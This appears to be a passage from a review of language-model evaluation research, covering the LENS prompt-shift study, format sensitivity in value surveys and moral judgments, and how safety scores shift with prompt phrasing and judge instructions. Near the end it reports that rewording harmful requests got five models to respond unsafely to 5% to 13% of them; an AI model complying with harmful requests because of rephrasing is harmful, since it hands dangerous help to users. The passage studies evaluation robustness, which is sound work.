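Seegmiller and Preum used 192 settings, each pairing training prompts from one period, group or place with test prompts from another. They trained three open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, on each of 27 sets of training prompts, producing 81 tuned models. Each set had 5,000 or 10,000 prompts, and the models were trained to imitate the replies of OpenAI's models to them.

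In each setting, the study compared the tuned model with a second model of the same size and design. For shifts over time, the second model's training prompts included some from the test period; for shifts between groups or places, they all came from the test group or place. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie.

The study's headline figure is an average "loss" of 73%, which is the share of comparisons that the model trained on other prompts lost to its rival, not a fall in accuracy. If both models answered every question correctly, but GPT-4o rated the rival's answer slightly more helpful 73 times out of 100, the loss rate would be 73% even though accuracy had not fallen.

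The splits also differ greatly, which the average doesn't show. The similarity scores in the table are MAUVE scores, which equal 1 for identical collections of text and averaged 0.96 for random samples of the WildChat prompts.

| Split | Similarity of prompts | Lost | Won | Tied | Lost by Qwen 7B | Lost by Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% | 44% | 45% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% | 88% | 89% |
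| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% | 88% | 88% |

When the shift was over time, the two models performed almost equally well. The older model lost about 54% of comparisons, excluding ties, though it tended to do worse as the gap between training and test prompts grew. The design made this result closer than the others, because the newer model was trained on all the prompts up to the test period, including those from the months used to train the older model.

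The results for user groups are harder to believe. Prompts from different groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate between groups was twice as high. Prompts from California and Tokyo were about as similar as prompts from two typical periods, but the loss rate between them was 77%. Something besides the measured shift must have contributed.

Repetition is one possible explanation. Heavy users repeatedly sent the same template with small changes, as Seegmiller and Preum noticed. The researchers kept exact duplicates out of the test, but a rival model trained on those users' prompts could still have learned from near copies of the test questions. Training pairs of models on random samples of the same prompts would have been a useful check, because the two models in each pair should win about equally often. They used random samples to measure how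 similar the prompts were, but report no loss rates for them.

Doubling the size of the Qwen model made almost no difference to the loss rates. But each model was compared with another of the same size, so the loss rates measure the advantage of having the right training prompts. The 14-billion-parameter model may well have given new users better answers than the 7-billion-parameter one, but these comparisons would not show it.

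LENS is most relevant to a company that tunes a small model on its own customers' messages and then attracts different customers. It is weak evidence about frontier models, whose developers train them on a far wider range of instructions than 10,000 prompts from one group. It does show that real prompts change. In a small sample that Seegmiller and Preum read by hand, later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting requirements.

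### Questions about values

Researchers also use prompts to find out what a model values, and the wording can affect their conclusions. Such questions usually have no answer key, so researchers can't dismiss a changed answer as an occasional mistake.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the surveys. Two researchers using different layouts could therefore reach different conclusions about which country's people a model thinks like.

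Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and reported in 2025 that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also re-examined this claim, and found similar preferences when they offered four options with no neutral one. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. This is more than an effect of wording, because adding an option changes the question itself. The result also doesn't prove that the model is impartial, because it may have learned to decline such comparisons and could still be biased when it has to choose. But the forced choices alone are poor evidence that it has a settled ranking of nationalities.

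Not every edit to a prompt affects a model's answer. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than changed when the models judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. The instructions to the models also varied with the point of view, so the retelling may not account for the whole effect, and nobody tested whether people's verdicts would change too.

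Changing only the instructions had a similar effect. When models had to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5%, ranging from 11% for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1. These figures come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. Ambiguous conflicts made up a much larger share of this sample than of the full set, so the sample exaggerates the difference between the effect of changing the instructions and that of making small edits to the story. Four reasoning models tested on a sample of the same design changed 19.4% of their verdicts, so they were not noticeably steadier.

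*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values that models express in short answers and in long ones. A multiple-choice survey may therefore be a poor predictor of the advice a model gives in a full conversation.

Until recently, it was unclear whether these problems also affected tests of harmful behaviour. In June, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) called format sensitivity in safety tests "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect", because most of the evidence came from tests of ability. Two months later, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reported that at least one other phrasing led to an unsafe response for 5% to 13% of the harmful requests that five models had handled safely in a standard phrasing.

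The judge's instructions can also change a safety score. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used a version of Claude Sonnet to judge whether models' responses were harmful, under 12 different sets of instructions. It called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the instructions. Most of the variation came from rewording alone, so two evaluators who believed they were applying the same standard could report rates of harmful responses that differed almost threefold.
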